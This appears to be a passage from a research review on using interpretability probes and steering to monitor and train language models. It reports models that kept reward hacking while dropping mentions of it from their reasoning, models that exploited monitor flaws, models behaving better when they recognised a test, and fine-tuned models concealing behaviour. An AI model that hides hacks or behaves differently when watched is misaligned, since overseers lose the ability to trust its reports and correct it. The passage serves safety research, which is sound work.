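Without the probe, training rewards both kinds of cheating equally. Once the probe is added, honest work earns more reward than cheating that the probe detects, as the developers intended, but cheating that it misses earns the most. The model can learn this undetected cheating only if it happens to try it during training. If it never does, training cannot reinforce it, and the model learns to do the work honestly.

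The same applies to an edit made during training. If the edit removes information from the activations that the task still rewards using, training favours any change to the weights that gets the information through in another form. Preventative steering uses the same pressure in reverse. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, saw this happen in an image classifier in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained it to tell landbirds from waterbirds using pictures in which the background always matched the bird, so the classifier could succeed by looking only at the background.

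During training, they erased the background from a middle layer with LEACE, whose guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Afterwards, the original linear probe did no better than chance at that layer (AUROC 0.44), and a newly fitted one did only slightly better (0.59). A nonlinear probe still read the background almost perfectly (above 0.98), and two layers later, linear probes worked again. The fourth condition therefore failed, because the background had passed through the erased layer in a form that the guarantee does not cover. In a separate run that penalised the classifier for relying on one fixed direction, the background shifted to a different direction. Recalculating the direction often enough tracked this shift.

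Even an intervention kept out of training can exert a little pressure on a model through the developers' decisions. If they train eight versions and release the one that sets off the fewest alarms, they have selected for few alarms. But this selection is far weaker than training, which adjusts billions of weights at each of thousands of steps. Google makes roughly the same distinction. According to passages quoted in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz's 2026 review of that model's safety report, the company uses what its monitors find to fix flaws in its training tasks, but avoids using the monitors' output as a training signal. It also lists probes among the safeguards that run when customers use the model.

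### Penalising what a model writes

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) also describes what happened when a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are ways of getting a high score without properly doing the task.

The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause.

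If the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The penalty therefore did little to reduce even the hacks the model mentioned, but a monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement.

In terms of the table above, the model lost nothing by leaving out the words, because it could hack just as well without them. This is a strong warning against penalising descriptions of bad behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. It is weaker evidence about activations, because the run was small, was not part of any production model, and involved no probe. A model can also stop writing about a hack more easily than it can stop representing the information it needs to carry one out.

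### Rewarding a model according to a probe

Goodfire deliberately made probes part of the training reward. In its earlier *Features as Rewards* work, it did this to reduce hallucination and found that the probe still worked as a monitor afterwards. In November 2026, experiments by Fel and colleagues applied the method to reward hacking. Booth reports in the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the researchers gave models mathematics puzzles and a file of answers, which they told the models not to open. Models learned to open the file almost every time under ordinary training, but almost never did when a probe for reward hacking lowered their reward.

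The effect carried over to a task that was not used in training with the probe. When given chess problems with an answer sheet, the ordinarily trained model looked at the sheet 99% of the time, and the model trained with the probe looked less than 1% of the time. Unlike the Google figures, these measure the behaviour itself, so the drop can't be explained by the model looking without mentioning it.

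Whether the probe still works afterwards depends partly on how it enters the training. Let *q* be the probe's score for an answer and π the probability that the model gives that answer. Training to lower the average score follows a gradient with two parts:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[q] = \mathbb{E}[\,q\, \nabla \log \pi\,] + \mathbb{E}[\nabla q]$$

The first part makes answers with high scores less likely. The second part changes the weights so that the same answer gets a lower score, which can happen without the model behaving any better. Developers can drop the second part by treating the score as a fixed number.

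Fel and colleagues found that keeping the second part badly damaged the original probe, even in runs where the hacking stopped. The original probe remained largely reliable when they removed that part. In most settings, including those where the original probe was damaged, a new linear probe fitted to the trained model could detect the concept again. This agrees with the earlier results on models trained against a fixed harmfulness probe.

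In another experiment, on harmful answers, a frozen copy of the original model read each answer, and a fixed direction in the copy's activations supplied the score. The model being trained can lower that score only by writing a different answer, not by rearranging its own activations. At the same level of usefulness, training with this score produced less harmful models than training with probes that the researchers kept updating, and it better preserved the researchers' ability to monitor the trained models.

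These are the most encouraging results so far for using probes in training, but they cover a narrow case. Fel and colleagues used models of up to 32 billion parameters, which Booth estimates are about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. Opening a forbidden file is also easy to define and count. Refitting a probe requires labelled examples of the behaviour. Developers have these for kinds of cheating they already know about, but not for an aim they have never seen. Goodfire also earns money by renting its interpretability tools to AI companies, so independent replications would be valuable.

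Other experiments had worse results. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a probe that detected almost perfectly whether a small model had solved an arithmetic problem. When they added the probe's score to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. *Steering RL Training* compared ways to prevent reward hacking in programming tasks and found that penalising suspicious answers worked better than screening them out. But some models learned to exploit flaws in the monitor, and inaccurate monitors made the penalised models worse at programming.

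Some safety researchers think developers shouldn't use interpretability tools in training at all. *goodfire and training on interpretability* describes the worry that a model penalised for detectable bad thoughts will learn to have them where the detector misses them, though it allows that Goodfire's approach may differ enough to matter. Critics also want to keep these tools out of training so they can be used to check the finished model independently. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* replies that some goals, such as getting a model to do something for the right reasons, are much easier to specify with the model's internals than with its output.

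The disagreement is partly about what a developer loses by using a probe in the reward. That probe is no longer an independent test of the trained model, even if it still scores well on known examples. A developer could keep other probes out of training to test the model, but if they read the same concept at the same layer, a change in the model that defeats one may defeat them all.

### Steering as a test of motives

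Developers also steer models to find out why they behave well, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* notes that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6's low deception rates were partly due to the model detecting that it was being tested. *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes reasoning in which Google's newest model decides against hijacking a compiler because otherwise "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper." That reason for behaving well might not apply when nobody is watching.

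The steering experiments in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can help to check whether a model behaves well partly because it knows it is being tested. If a model misbehaves in 1% of cases normally and in 8% when steering suppresses its awareness of the test, some of its good behaviour probably depended on that awareness.

Korznikov and colleagues found that even steering along random directions can cause misbehaviour, so the comparison needs a control. Developers should also steer with random vectors of the same size and look for misbehaviour beyond what those produce. If behaviour doesn't change, the model may be well behaved, or the steering may not have removed its awareness of the test.

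Fonseca Rivera and Africa warn that a model that can detect steering could treat it as one more sign of a test. Models that had not been trained to detect steering detected very little of it, so this is not yet a reason to discard the results, though it gives developers a reason not to train models to detect steering and then rely on steering to test them.

### Steering dishonest models towards honesty

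Experiments with honesty come closest to the original problem, because some of them used a model that had learned a behaviour in training and then concealed it. Researchers found an honesty direction in Llama 3.3 70B by comparing its activations when it was told to be honest with those when it was told to deceive. They steered the model along that direction whenever its activations fell on the dishonest side of a threshold.

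Steering raised the honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2% on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to contradict what they know. In a version of the game Among Us, where impostors have to lie to win, steering only the impostors raised their opponents' win rate from 49% to 95%. In models that others had fine-tuned to hide a particular behaviour and not admit to it, an AI investigator uncovered the behaviour in 42% to 44% of cases without steering and in 83% to 91% with it.

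The direction came from the original model but still worked on these fine-tuned versions. A developer could therefore find a direction in a model it trusts and use it to question a later model it doesn't trust. That makes honesty steering promising for audits, where a loss of general ability matters less than in ordinary use. On everyday requests, a judge preferred the steered model's answers only about 9% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. A gentler version of the edit raised this to about 42% and still brought the MASK score to 75.5%.

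Making a model more honest also did not fully correct its other behaviour. The researchers applied honesty steering to a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Its honesty score rose from 46.2% to 79.4%, above that of the model before fine-tuning, but the share of misaligned answers fell only from about 41% to 24%. None of these models had been trained with the steering active, so the results apply only to models that had no chance to adapt to it.
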